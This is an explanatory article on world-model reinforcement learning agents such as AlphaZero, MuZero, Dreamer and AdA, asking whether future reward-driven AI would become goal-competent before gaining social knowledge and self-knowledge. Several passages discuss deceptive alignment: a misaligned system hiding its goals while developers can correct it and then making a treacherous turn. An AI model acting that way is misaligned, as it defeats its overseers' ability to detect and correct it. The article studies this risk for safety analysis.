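# World-model reinforcement learning and brain-like AGI: would the successors to language models gain goals before self-knowledge?

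## Two orders in which an AI can gain goals and knowledge

World-model reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an AI agent learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and learns to predict the results of its actions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do nearly anything people can. Brain-like AGI is Steven Byrnes's name for a possible future form that uses the brain's main learning methods and takes its goals from reward. Some researchers expect such systems to overtake language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn first by predicting human text.

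Language models learned a lot about people, and about AI, before they could pursue a goal for long. A system that learns from reward might develop in the opposite order, becoming good at achieving its goals while it still understands little about people or itself. AI safety researchers have not settled whether this would happen, or whether such a system, if it were misaligned (had aims its designers did not want), would fail visibly while people could still correct it.

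### The reinforcement learning loop

An agent in a small maze with one exit receives an observation at each step, such as the wall or doorway in front of it, and chooses an action (forward, left or right). The maze then returns a new observation and a reward, which is 1 when the agent steps through the exit and 0 otherwise. The part of the agent that turns observations into actions is its policy, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The designers write the reward function, which is the rule that scores each step, but they don't specify the route.

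Since reward arrives only at the exit, the agent needs some way of judging steps it takes far from there. A value function does this job: it estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines value through the return, the sum of all later rewards, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

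G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it under its current policy. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the exit in 15 steps earns 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, while one that takes 17 steps earns about 0.84, so training favours the shorter route. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count. The designers' choice of γ therefore determines how far ahead the agent pursues its goals.

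The formula also shows how the agent can learn values without waiting for the end of each walk. The return now equals the present reward plus γ times the return one step later, so the agent can correct each estimate by means of the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, and α is the size of the correction. Suppose all values start at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the agent reaches the exit, the value of the square it came from rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time it passes through the square before that one, that square's value rises to about 0.25. After many walks, the values increase towards the exit from every part of the maze, so an agent that always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value walks straight out. It never needs to represent who built the maze, or that it is a program in training.

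A world model is a learned predictor of what happens next, given the current situation and an action. Agents without one are called model-free. If someone locks a door in the maze, a model-free agent has to bump into it repeatedly before its learned values around the door fall. An agent with a world model can record the change, try out routes in the model and take the best one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1991, as an influential early design. In Dyna, each real step trains both the policy and the model, and the policy then gets extra practice on steps the model generates.

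A world model's contents depend on what its designers train it to predict. *Reinforcement Learning* describes some world models that predict the whole next observation and others that predict only rewards or values, and so can leave out anything that doesn't affect them. If a person is added to the maze, along with a penalty for collisions, the model will learn to predict the person's path. It may predict that path much as it would predict a rolling ball's. Training favors representing what the person believes or wants only if beliefs and wants change the agent's observations or rewards in ways that a simpler pattern does not capture.

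### Why language models knew about people first

Developers train a language model in the opposite order. In the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and training raises the probability of the one that followed. The network takes no actions with consequences and receives no reward from an environment during this stage. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The reward may come from a second network trained to predict human ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

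People wrote most of that text, and a good deal of it is about people. Keeping track of what a character in a story knows helps to predict what the character will say next. Psychologists test this ability in children with the false-belief task, in which a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) compares how people and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, responded to such stories. Both tended to attribute the outdated belief to a character who had not seen the move, but GPT-3's predictions could not fully account for how strongly people did so.

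Its successor GPT-4 solved 75% of the false-belief tasks in a study by Michal Kosinski, about the level of six-year-old children, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). GPT-4 could have reached that score by memorising test questions, so a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories for the study. There is also good evidence for scepticism. In one classic story, a bag holds popcorn but is labelled "chocolate", and a character who reads the label forms a false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories that removed the false belief, and the older GPT-3.5 often answered as though it were still there. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) makes the sceptical case about a model from 2024.

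The social knowledge of these early models was brittle, but for the question of order it matters more how little else they could do unaided. The evaluation organisation METR measures this with a 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the best models had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-5, in August 2025, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has marked any figure above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks.

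These time horizons don't track difficulty evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed them from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Scores on false-belief stories and coding tasks also have no common unit, so nobody can say exactly how far one ability led the other. But the order is hard to dispute, because models that lost track of a task within minutes could already identify, much of the time, what a character in a story wrongly believed.

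Text can also teach a model about AI. Berglund et al.'s *Taken out of context* (2023) lists some ways a language model might work out from its training data that it is a language model. The data may include text written by other language models, and transcripts of people testing similar models for self-knowledge. A subtler clue is that people have used language in far more places and periods than the data cover, a skew one would expect if the reader is a certain kind of language model.

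A model can know about language models without knowing that it is one. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes general information about the world, including how machine learning works, from "self-locating" information about which system the model is, which laboratory is training it, and on what reward. Pre-training text contains plenty of general information but much less that is self-locating. Developers later train the model to introduce itself correctly, and GPT-4 said that it was GPT-4, a language model trained by OpenAI. It might have learned this sentence only as the right reply to a certain question. Carlsmith is wary of that explanation when the claim fits coherently with the rest of what a model does. That seems the right test, because a system that knows the fact, and not just the sentence, should also use it when nobody asks.

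### AlphaZero: skill without a wider world

AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, is the clearest example of the opposite profile. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with no human games to copy. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe a single neural network that outputs a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of the final result (the value function). The reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

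Training began with random play. Before each move the program ran 800 simulated continuations, using the network to steer the search towards promising lines. Afterwards it shifted the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured, and its value estimate towards the actual result of the game. A better network improved the search, which then gave the network better targets. In chess the program overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess engine, after four hours. The full run lasted nine hours and 44 million games. In the match that followed, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none.

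A system pursues a goal competently when it reliably brings about the same outcome from many starting points and against resistance. AlphaZero meets that standard. When Silver and colleagues started matches from each of the twelve most common human openings, AlphaZero beat Stockfish from every one.

Yet the network's only input in chess is a set of 119 grids the size of the board. They record the placement of the pieces in the last eight positions, along with repetitions, the colour to move, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress. They contain no information about who the opponent is, or about DeepMind, computers or training. The program also does not need a theory of the opponent's mind. Both players see the whole board, so neither can hold a false belief about where a piece is, and the search uses the same network to pick the other side's moves. Silver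 and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes.

AlphaZero therefore shows that, in a closed world, a system can be very skilled at reaching a goal with no social knowledge or self-knowledge. Its designers supplied the exact rules, so it had a perfect world model from the start, and nothing outside the board could affect the result. A household robot or an agent that runs a business would have neither advantage. People would be among the main causes of what happened to it, and an agent that could not predict them might never become competent. Much of the disagreement about future systems is over how capable they can become in the real world before they have to learn about people and themselves.

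### The two orders, and three kinds of knowledge

An AI can become competent at pursuing goals before it gains social knowledge and situational awareness (the agent-first order) or after (the knowledge-first order). Situational awareness means a system's knowledge of what it is, how its developers train and watch it, and where it is now. Either order can apply to a single training run, in which abilities emerge one after another, or to successive generations of a design, in which early versions have one ability and only later ones have both. The timescale matters because people have months or years to react to a weak generation but perhaps only hours to react to a phase of one run.

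Both definitions must leave out knowledge of the physical world, because an agent that moves objects has to know how objects move, and so gains this knowledge along with competence in either order. Discussions of "world models" often fail to distinguish physical knowledge from social knowledge, which is knowledge of what other minds believe, want and will do, and from self-knowledge, which for an AI is situational awareness. A warehouse robot could predict to the centimetre how a stack of boxes will fall without knowing that the supervisor thinks the stack is safe. It could also predict the supervisor's beliefs and behaviour well without knowing that the supervisor's notes will determine how its own software changes next week.

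An AI's self-knowledge can be partial. Carlsmith imagines a robot butler that must know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, what time it is to schedule appointments, and which tasks it can manage. The butler could know all this without knowing anything about its reward process, and Carlsmith allows that some work, such as coding, may require an AI to have much less awareness of its situation. An agent-first system would therefore know some things about itself but might lack knowledge of its training and oversight.

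The order may matter because the most worrying kind of deception requires both goals and knowledge. To behave well only while its developers can correct it, a system needs a goal that extends beyond the present task, an idea of what the developers want to see, and the knowledge that they can change it. A system that had all three before its goals became unwelcome could hide those goals from the start, and people might discover them only after a treacherous turn, when it no longer had to pretend. A system with only the goal would have no reason to hide it. It would pursue the goal openly and probably clumsily, in what some writers call a sordid stumble, and its developers would be warned while they could still act. Gaining knowledge first may also reduce the risk, however, since Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, holds that deception is very unlikely in a model that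 understands what its training is for before it becomes strongly goal-directed.

### What would count as a successor in December 2026

The leading AI systems are language models further trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, and they already work as agents. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. Reinforcement learning has driven the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the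 results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None of them, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the institute's standard for employees.

Language models already get a great deal of reinforcement learning, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reports successful use of world models in language-model agents, so neither feature seems enough to mark out a new kind of system. A successor is better defined as a system whose competence comes mainly from reward and its own experience rather than from human text. AlphaZero fits this definition because it would be just as capable without any human text. A coding agent would lose nearly all its competence without that text, however much reinforcement learning it has had, because a network that starts from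 random settings produces gibberish, almost never passes a test, and so gets almost no reward to learn from.

Some systems will be borderline cases. An agent might start as a language model and then learn from its own experience for years, until most of its skill came from that experience. It would count as a successor by this definition, but it could hardly follow the agent-first order, because it would have started with what human text conveys about people and about AI. A system that started without text could acquire the same knowledge later by learning to read. How long it went without that knowledge would depend partly on when its developers gave it text.

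## Dreamer: agents trained inside a learned world model

AlphaZero could search ahead because its designers had programmed in the rules of each game. Nobody can write down such rules for most real tasks, so an agent that plans has to learn what its actions will lead to. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built such an agent, MuZero, from three learned functions. The representation function turns past observations into a hidden state, a set of numbers that doesn't have to hold enough information to redraw the screen. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The prediction function gives each hidden state a value and a probability for every action. A tree search uses these functions to simulate 800 continuations per move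 in board games and 50 in Atari video games, and MuZero is more likely to play the actions the search visited most. Training adjusts the functions to predict rewards, values and the search's choices over five-step stretches of play. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and beat the best earlier agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. The method did not cover games such as poker, in which players have to work out what their opponents hold.

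### DreamerV3: practice in imagination

The Dreamer agents use their world model for practice, and do no searching when they act. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. At each step its world model receives an image x and the agent's last action a. It keeps a memory h of what has happened so far and a compact code z for the present moment:

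h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))

z(t) ~ q(z | h(t), x(t))

ẑ(t) ~ p(z | h(t))

The sign ~ means that the network samples from a range of possibilities. The encoder q computes the code from the memory and the image, while the predictor p predicts the same code from the memory alone. In the maze of the previous section, h might record the corridors the agent has already walked and z the walls now in view. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward, predict whether the episode will continue, and reconstruct the image. Training penalises errors in all of these and any gap between the encoder's code and the predictor's.

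Once the guesses are good, the model no longer needs new images. It can start from a real situation, take in a series of actions and predict one state after another, as *DreamTest* (2026) explains. Researchers call this imagination, although the agent never has to turn the codes back into pictures.

DreamerV3's policy (the actor) learns entirely from imagined sequences. Its value function (the critic) learns mainly from them, but also trains on stored real experience, which gets less weight. Each imagined sequence begins at a situation from the agent's stored experience and runs for 16 steps, which in the video game Minecraft is less than a second of play. Most rewards lie further away than that, so the critic has to estimate what comes after the sequence stops. DreamerV3 combines imagined rewards and the critic's estimates in a quantity called the λ-return, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning*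 (2026) writes in this form:

R(t) = r(t) + γ·[(1 − λ)·v(t+1) + λ·R(t+1)]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's value for a state, and γ is the discount factor. λ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to the rest of the imagined sequence rather than to the critic's value for the next state. No imagined steps follow the last state, so R there equals the critic's value.

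Suppose an imagined sequence has three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 1, and the critic values the states that follow them at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, the calculation runs backwards from the end:

R(3) = 1 + 0.9·[0.2·0.2 + 0.8·0.2] = 1.18

R(2) = 0 + 0.9·[0.2·0.6 + 0.8·1.18] ≈ 0.96

R(1) = 0 + 0.9·[0.2·0.5 + 0.8·0.96] ≈ 0.78

With λ = 0, the first step's return would have been 0.45, because the calculation would have stopped at the critic's value of 0.5 for the next state. With λ = 1, it would have been about 0.96, because the imagined reward would have counted in full. Training moves the critic's estimates towards the λ-returns. If the critic's estimate for the starting state was 0.5, the action taken there turned out 0.28 better than expected, so training makes the actor more likely to choose it again.

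DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of γ = 0.997 in training. At Minecraft's 20 steps per second, a reward 17 seconds away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 20 minutes away, roughly the time an experienced player needs to find a diamond, counts for practically nothing. DreamerV3 can still learn to find a diamond because it also collects rewards along a chain of twelve items, starting with wood and continuing through better tools. Its long-range goal is therefore closer to a chain of short ones, and its training barely favours giving up a reward now for a larger one several minutes later, which it would have to do to deceive its developers until it was safe to stop.

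Within this limit DreamerV3 is very competent. It outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, without retuning between them. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, without learning from human recordings. The setting was somewhat easier than the ordinary game because blocks broke faster, a single command replaced the usual crafting steps, and the agent received its inventory as data. Even so, none of the other algorithms in the comparison got past the iron pickaxe, the tool a player needs to mine diamonds.

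Hafner and colleagues ran one ablation (an experiment that switches off part of a system) that is especially relevant to whether goals or knowledge come first. They stopped either the reward and value errors or the image-redrawing errors from shaping the world model's codes, and found that performance depended mostly on redrawing the image. DreamerV3 therefore gets much of its competence by learning to predict whatever it sees, useful or not, and in this respect it is more like a language model than MuZero is. If people were often in view, its world model would have to learn something about how they move and act, even if no reward depended on them.

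An agent may also lose a skill even though its world model still predicts the task well. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) describes agents of this type that learned four small tasks in succession. With ordinary replay of old experience, none of three runs kept all four skills, although the world models still predicted the old tasks well enough for the agents to practise on those predictions. In a second version, the agents regularly imagined attempts at the earlier tasks, graded them with their own reward and value predictions, and learned to copy the best quarter. All three runs then kept all four skills.

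### Dreamer 4: learning from recorded play

DreamerV3 had to fail in Minecraft for hundreds of hours before it succeeded. Failing does little harm in a game, but a half-trained robot could injure someone or break itself. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore set their next agent, Dreamer 4, the harder problem of learning to find diamonds from recordings alone, without practicing in the game. The recordings were 2,541 hours of play by contractors, with every mouse movement and key press. OpenAI had collected them for its own Minecraft agent, VPT.

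Dreamer 4's world model has two parts. A tokenizer of 400 million parameters compresses each video frame into 256 tokens, which are short lists of numbers. It is trained to reconstruct whole frames when up to 90% of their patches are hidden. A transformer of 1.6 billion parameters, the type of network used in language models, then predicts the tokens of the next frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.

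The transformer makes these predictions by removing noise. In training, the designers mix the tokens of a real frame with random noise, and the network learns to recover the clean version. Video models of this sort often start from pure noise and generate a frame in 64 or more small steps. That was far too slow here, producing less than one frame per second. Dreamer 4's method, shortcut forcing, cuts the number of steps to four. The designers tell the network how large a step to take, and train each large step to end where two steps of half the size would. They also give every frame in a sequence its own level of noise, which teaches the network to continue from an imperfect past, because in imagination its past consists of its own earlier predictions.

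Hafner and colleagues measured the effect of these choices in ablations, scoring generated video by its statistical distance from real video (lower is better). Cutting the steps from 64 to four with no other change raised the distance from 306 to 875, and shortcut training brought it back to 329. Further changes, such as having the network predict the clean tokens directly and giving it more tokens per frame, lowered it to 57, with the model generating 21 frames per second on one chip.

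Training has three phases. In the first, the tokenizer and transformer learn to predict video. In the second, the designers add a task label such as "mine log" or "craft stone pickaxe", and the network learns to predict the contractors' next actions (imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning) and the reward for each task. The rewards come from the dataset's event records, which show when a player obtained an item. Only the third phase uses reinforcement learning. The designers freeze the transformer and train the policy on imagined sequences that start from recorded situations. Training makes an action more likely if its λ-return exceeds the critic's estimate and less likely otherwise, regardless of the size of the difference. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one learned by imitating the contractors.

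Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in hour-long episodes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. The agents saw only the screen and used an ordinary mouse and keyboard. A player who takes 20 minutes to reach a diamond performs about 24,000 actions, at 20 per second. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 episodes in which each agent obtained each item. VPT had imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, using actions that another network inferred. Three other agents imitated the contractors. The first started from random settings, the second from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and the third from Dreamer 4's world model. Dreamer 4 is this third agent after further practice in imagination.

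| Item | Dreamer 4 | Imitation from world model | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from scratch | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
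| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Practice in imagination added almost nothing to imitation for items up to the stone pickaxe. It helped more with later items, raising the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cutting the average time to reach one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Only Dreamer 4 found any diamonds, in seven of 1,000 episodes. Imitation also worked better when it started from the world model than when it started from Gemma 3, which had been trained on far more data of other kinds. Learning to predict the game seems to have prepared the agent better for playing it than general knowledge of images and text did.

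Dreamer 4's competence came partly from a hand-written sequence of 25 prompts that set each task during the test, from gathering ten logs to the final "mine diamond". An imitation agent built on the same world model crafted an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes when trained with task labels, but in only 0.1% when trained without them. Dreamer 4 can pursue each short goal with some skill, but its designers supplied the overall plan. Hafner and colleagues list discovering such intermediate goals automatically as future work.

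### How much of this is learning from reward?

DreamerV3 counts as a successor to language models, since its skill comes from reward and its own experience. Dreamer 4 is a much less clear case. It uses no text, but nearly everything else it learns from comes from people: the video, the actions, the records behind its rewards and the order of its tasks. Its experience in the third phase is its own only in that its policy chose the imagined actions. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* calls Dreamer 4's training recipe similar in spirit to that of language models, since both start with prediction on a large human dataset and then apply reinforcement learning to sequences that a model generates.

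Work since then has mostly moved further in this direction. The strongest follow-up so far is Mirror, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent differently from Dreamer. A video planner with 14 billion parameters generates the next few frames from the current screen, as a skilled player would produce them. A separate video-to-action model predicts the key presses and mouse movements that would turn the current frame into the planned one. At first its guesses are random. The agent carries out each guess, observes the result, and learns which action led to which change. It learns from its own experience, without any reward, and follows more of the plan as it improves.

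When Ryu and colleagues gave Mirror recorded actions to learn from, as Dreamer 4 had, it obtained diamonds in 5.5% of episodes, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. They argue that the planner can learn both how the world works and what to do from plain video, which is abundant, while a Dreamer-style agent needs video labelled with actions. Dreamer 4's policy does need those labels, but its world model can learn physics mainly from unlabelled video. It learned to respond to actions almost as accurately when just 100 of its 2,541 hours of video had action labels. The diamond comparison is also limited because Mirror succeeded in only seven of 128 test episodes, and its planner was much larger than Dreamer 4 and had learned from internet video.

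DreamerV3 is a closer comparison for the version of Mirror trained without rewards or recorded actions. After about 140 hours of play, Mirror crafted an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes and DreamerV3 in 1.7%, even though DreamerV3 had rewards and an easier version of the game. But Mirror's planner had already been trained on thousands of hours of video of people playing Minecraft. The result shows how much human examples can reduce the need for exploration, which gives developers a strong reason to use them.

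Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its four-billion-parameter agent, Pan, treats a later frame of an internet video as the goal for the earlier frames and learns to estimate how likely a player is to reach it. Pan then learns to use the controls from a smaller set of recordings that include actions. Others have reused Dreamer 4's design more directly. In *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints*, Hansen and Wang trained a smaller version of its world model on 427 hours of data from 210 control tasks to study when such models hallucinate. The independent reproduction *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* covers all the training phases, including practice in imagination, but its released agent performs only one simple task, catching a ball in a cup.

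### What a Dreamer agent knows

Dreamer 4 has physical knowledge, at least of Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside its world model, which generated every frame in response to mouse and keyboard input. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, rowing a boat and going through a portal. With the best earlier model, the player completed five, and that model tended to generate large structures the player hadn't built. Dreamer 4's model is far from a full copy of the game. It uses only the previous 9.6 seconds as context, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason.

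Its training offers much less about other minds. None of its 20 tasks involves another player, and it can predict the monsters without attributing beliefs to them. The only people in the data are the players whose gameplay was recorded, and the design removes most of the need to understand them. The world model receives the player's next action as an input, so it has to predict what a swing of the axe will do, but not whether or why the player will swing it. The policy does learn to predict actions from task labels when it imitates the contractors, which gives it some limited knowledge of what people do when they want something.

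A model trained on video without action labels must predict the player as well as the game. Given a scene and a prompt such as "chop down the tree", Mirror's planner generates what a competent person would do next. This is closer to social knowledge than anything in DreamerV3, though it may be only familiarity with common sequences of play. A better test would be a video version of the false-belief task, in which a player returns to a chest that someone else has emptied. Recordings of one person gathering materials probably contain few such scenes, but internet video contains many. A Dreamer-like agent that learned from all of it might acquire social knowledge well before it could pursue long-term goals.

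In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four language-model agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon one instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents split up the work, wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters, died 605 times and won after 27 hours. They also kept track of each other's claims. When one agent reported that it was returning with twelve portions of blaze powder, a second after it had burned to death carrying them, a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Their task was easier than Dreamer 4's in one important way, since a software library handled walking, digging and crafting, whereas Dreamer 4 had to work from pixels with a mouse. But the systems that began with human text are far ahead at planning over many hours, for which Dreamer 4 relied on its designers'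 list.

The Dreamer agents lack self-knowledge most of all. Rosas (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguishes models of how the environment responds to actions, models of how the agent responds to observations, and models of the two together. Dreamer's world model is of the first kind. Hafner and colleagues designed Dreamer 4's transformer so that the policy can draw on the world model's predictions, but those predictions cannot draw on the agent's current task, and only its actions can affect them. They did this to stop the model from confusing what the agent is trying to do with what will happen. It also means that the world model has no direct access to the agent's aims.

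The agents do learn some facts about themselves as characters in the game. DreamerV3 predicts at every step whether the episode will continue, and since Minecraft episodes end when the player dies, it learns to predict its character's death. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) adds a limited kind of self-assessment by giving DreamerV3 and three related agents a learned estimate of how reliable their predictions are. In one maze, the agent that acted on this estimate reached the goal in 190 steps, while ordinary DreamerV3 took 362.

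Nothing comparable gives a Dreamer agent information about its training or its developers. The game screen does not show the reward function, the discount factor or the penalty that keeps Dreamer 4 close to human behaviour, and no action in the game can change them. Training also doesn't favour distinguishing imagined experience from real experience, because the same policy has to do well in both. The conclusion that the agents lack this knowledge rests on their inputs and training, not on a search inside the networks, but it is hard to see where the knowledge would come from. DreamerV3 therefore became competent at short-term goals without social knowledge or situational awareness, as the agent-first order predicts, though its world contained no developers to learn about.

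## AdA and SIMA 2: agents trained across many generated worlds

DreamerV3 had to learn each new task from scratch. Google DeepMind has also trained single agents on so many worlds that they learn how to handle new ones. AdA (2023) started from random weights and used no human data. SIMA 2 (2025) started as a language model, so it had already learned a lot about people before its first game.

### AdA: learning to learn

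Bauer, Baumli, Behbahani and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained AdA (Adaptive Agent) in a simulated 3D world called XLand 2.0. Each task combines a game with a landscape and sometimes other players, a scheme taken from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). The game sets a goal for each player, a condition such as two objects being near each other, and the agent receives reward only while its goal is met.

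XLand 2.0 also has production rules, which work like simple chemistry. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere and a black cube come near each other, both vanish and a purple cube and a new black cube appear. If the goal requires a purple cube and the world starts without one, the agent has to bring the right pair together. Combining the wrong pair may destroy an object the agent needs. The designers can show the rules or hide some of them, and the agent can discover hidden rules only by experiment. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, and AdA's designers sampled 25 billion of them for training.

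AdA gets several attempts, called trials, at each task. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world returns to its starting state but AdA keeps its memory. In training, it had between one and six trials before the designers cleared its memory and moved AdA to another task. Training changes the network's connections over billions of steps, but those connections stay fixed in a test, so AdA has to hold whatever it learns about a new task in memory. This method, called meta-reinforcement learning, favours a policy that uses early trials to find out the rules and later trials to use them.

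AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a network that can draw on stored traces of its recent past, here about 1,800 steps or four minutes of play. A plain recurrent network, which must compress its past into a fixed-size set of numbers, did not learn to adapt in XLand 2.0. AdA also has a small world model, closer to MuZero's than to Dreamer's, which predicts rewards, values and action probabilities four steps ahead but does not predict images.

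Most of the 25 billion tasks would teach a beginner little, because they are too hard or too easy. Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of choosing better ones automatically. No-op filtering compares AdA's score on a new task with that of a control policy that does nothing, and keeps the task only if the two scores meet certain conditions. This can remove tasks whose goals are met without any action. Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of the tasks on which AdA seems to have most left to gain. To find them, it estimates regret, the gap between the reward AdA collected and the most it could have collected. That maximum is unknown, so the method relies on substitutes such as the size of AdA's prediction errors. A new task enters the archive if its estimated regret is higher than the lowest already there. The estimate uses only the last trial, so a task stays in the archive if AdA still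 does badly after several chances to learn it.

Both methods clearly beat random sampling, and replay worked best. The training tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although neither method selects tasks for complexity. The single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, which at 7.5 steps per second is more than 400 years of play.

AdA's score rose with extra trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Bauer and colleagues also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and human players. Median scores rose with practice for both, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the people did, especially over the first few trials. In one task, where combining the wrong objects leads to a dead end, AdA tried out combinations in its first trial or two, then collected the right objects with less and less wasted movement. Given eight trials, it did almost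 as well as a version with extra training on the test tasks.

The human players reported lag, so the comparison is better evidence about speed of learning than about skill. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA can experiment with almost anything its worlds contain, but this ability doesn't seem to extend beyond the variety of those worlds.

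AdA is a clearer agent-first case than Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings of people. AdA's inputs include some facts about its own situation: the last reward, the trial and the time. But knowing where the reward comes from, or that a training process later changes the network, wouldn't help it with any task in XLand. Each of AdA's goals is given as an input and lasts only as long as the task, which was at most four minutes in the main training runs. A version trained on up to 24 trials per task kept improving for more than half an hour.

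Bauer and colleagues trained a separate agent on a mixture of solo tasks and tasks with a partner who had the same goal. They then tested it on 216 new cooperative tasks that one player could have solved alone. Two copies of the agent did much better together than one copy with a partner that acted randomly. In a task where they had to pass objects over a wall, the copies explored at first, sometimes separately, and later divided the work. An agent could learn to do this by predicting what its partner usually does next. Because the partner in these tests was a copy with the same goal, the agent had little to gain from representing aims different from its own.

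### Hide-and-seek: what competition teaches about others

An opponent gives an agent more reason to understand another player. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) tested what agents would learn from competition alone. They put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step the hiders received +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

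Although they received no direct reward for it, the agents learned to use boxes and ramps because each team's progress created a new problem for the other.

| Episodes so far (approximate) | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early training | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
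| 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter |
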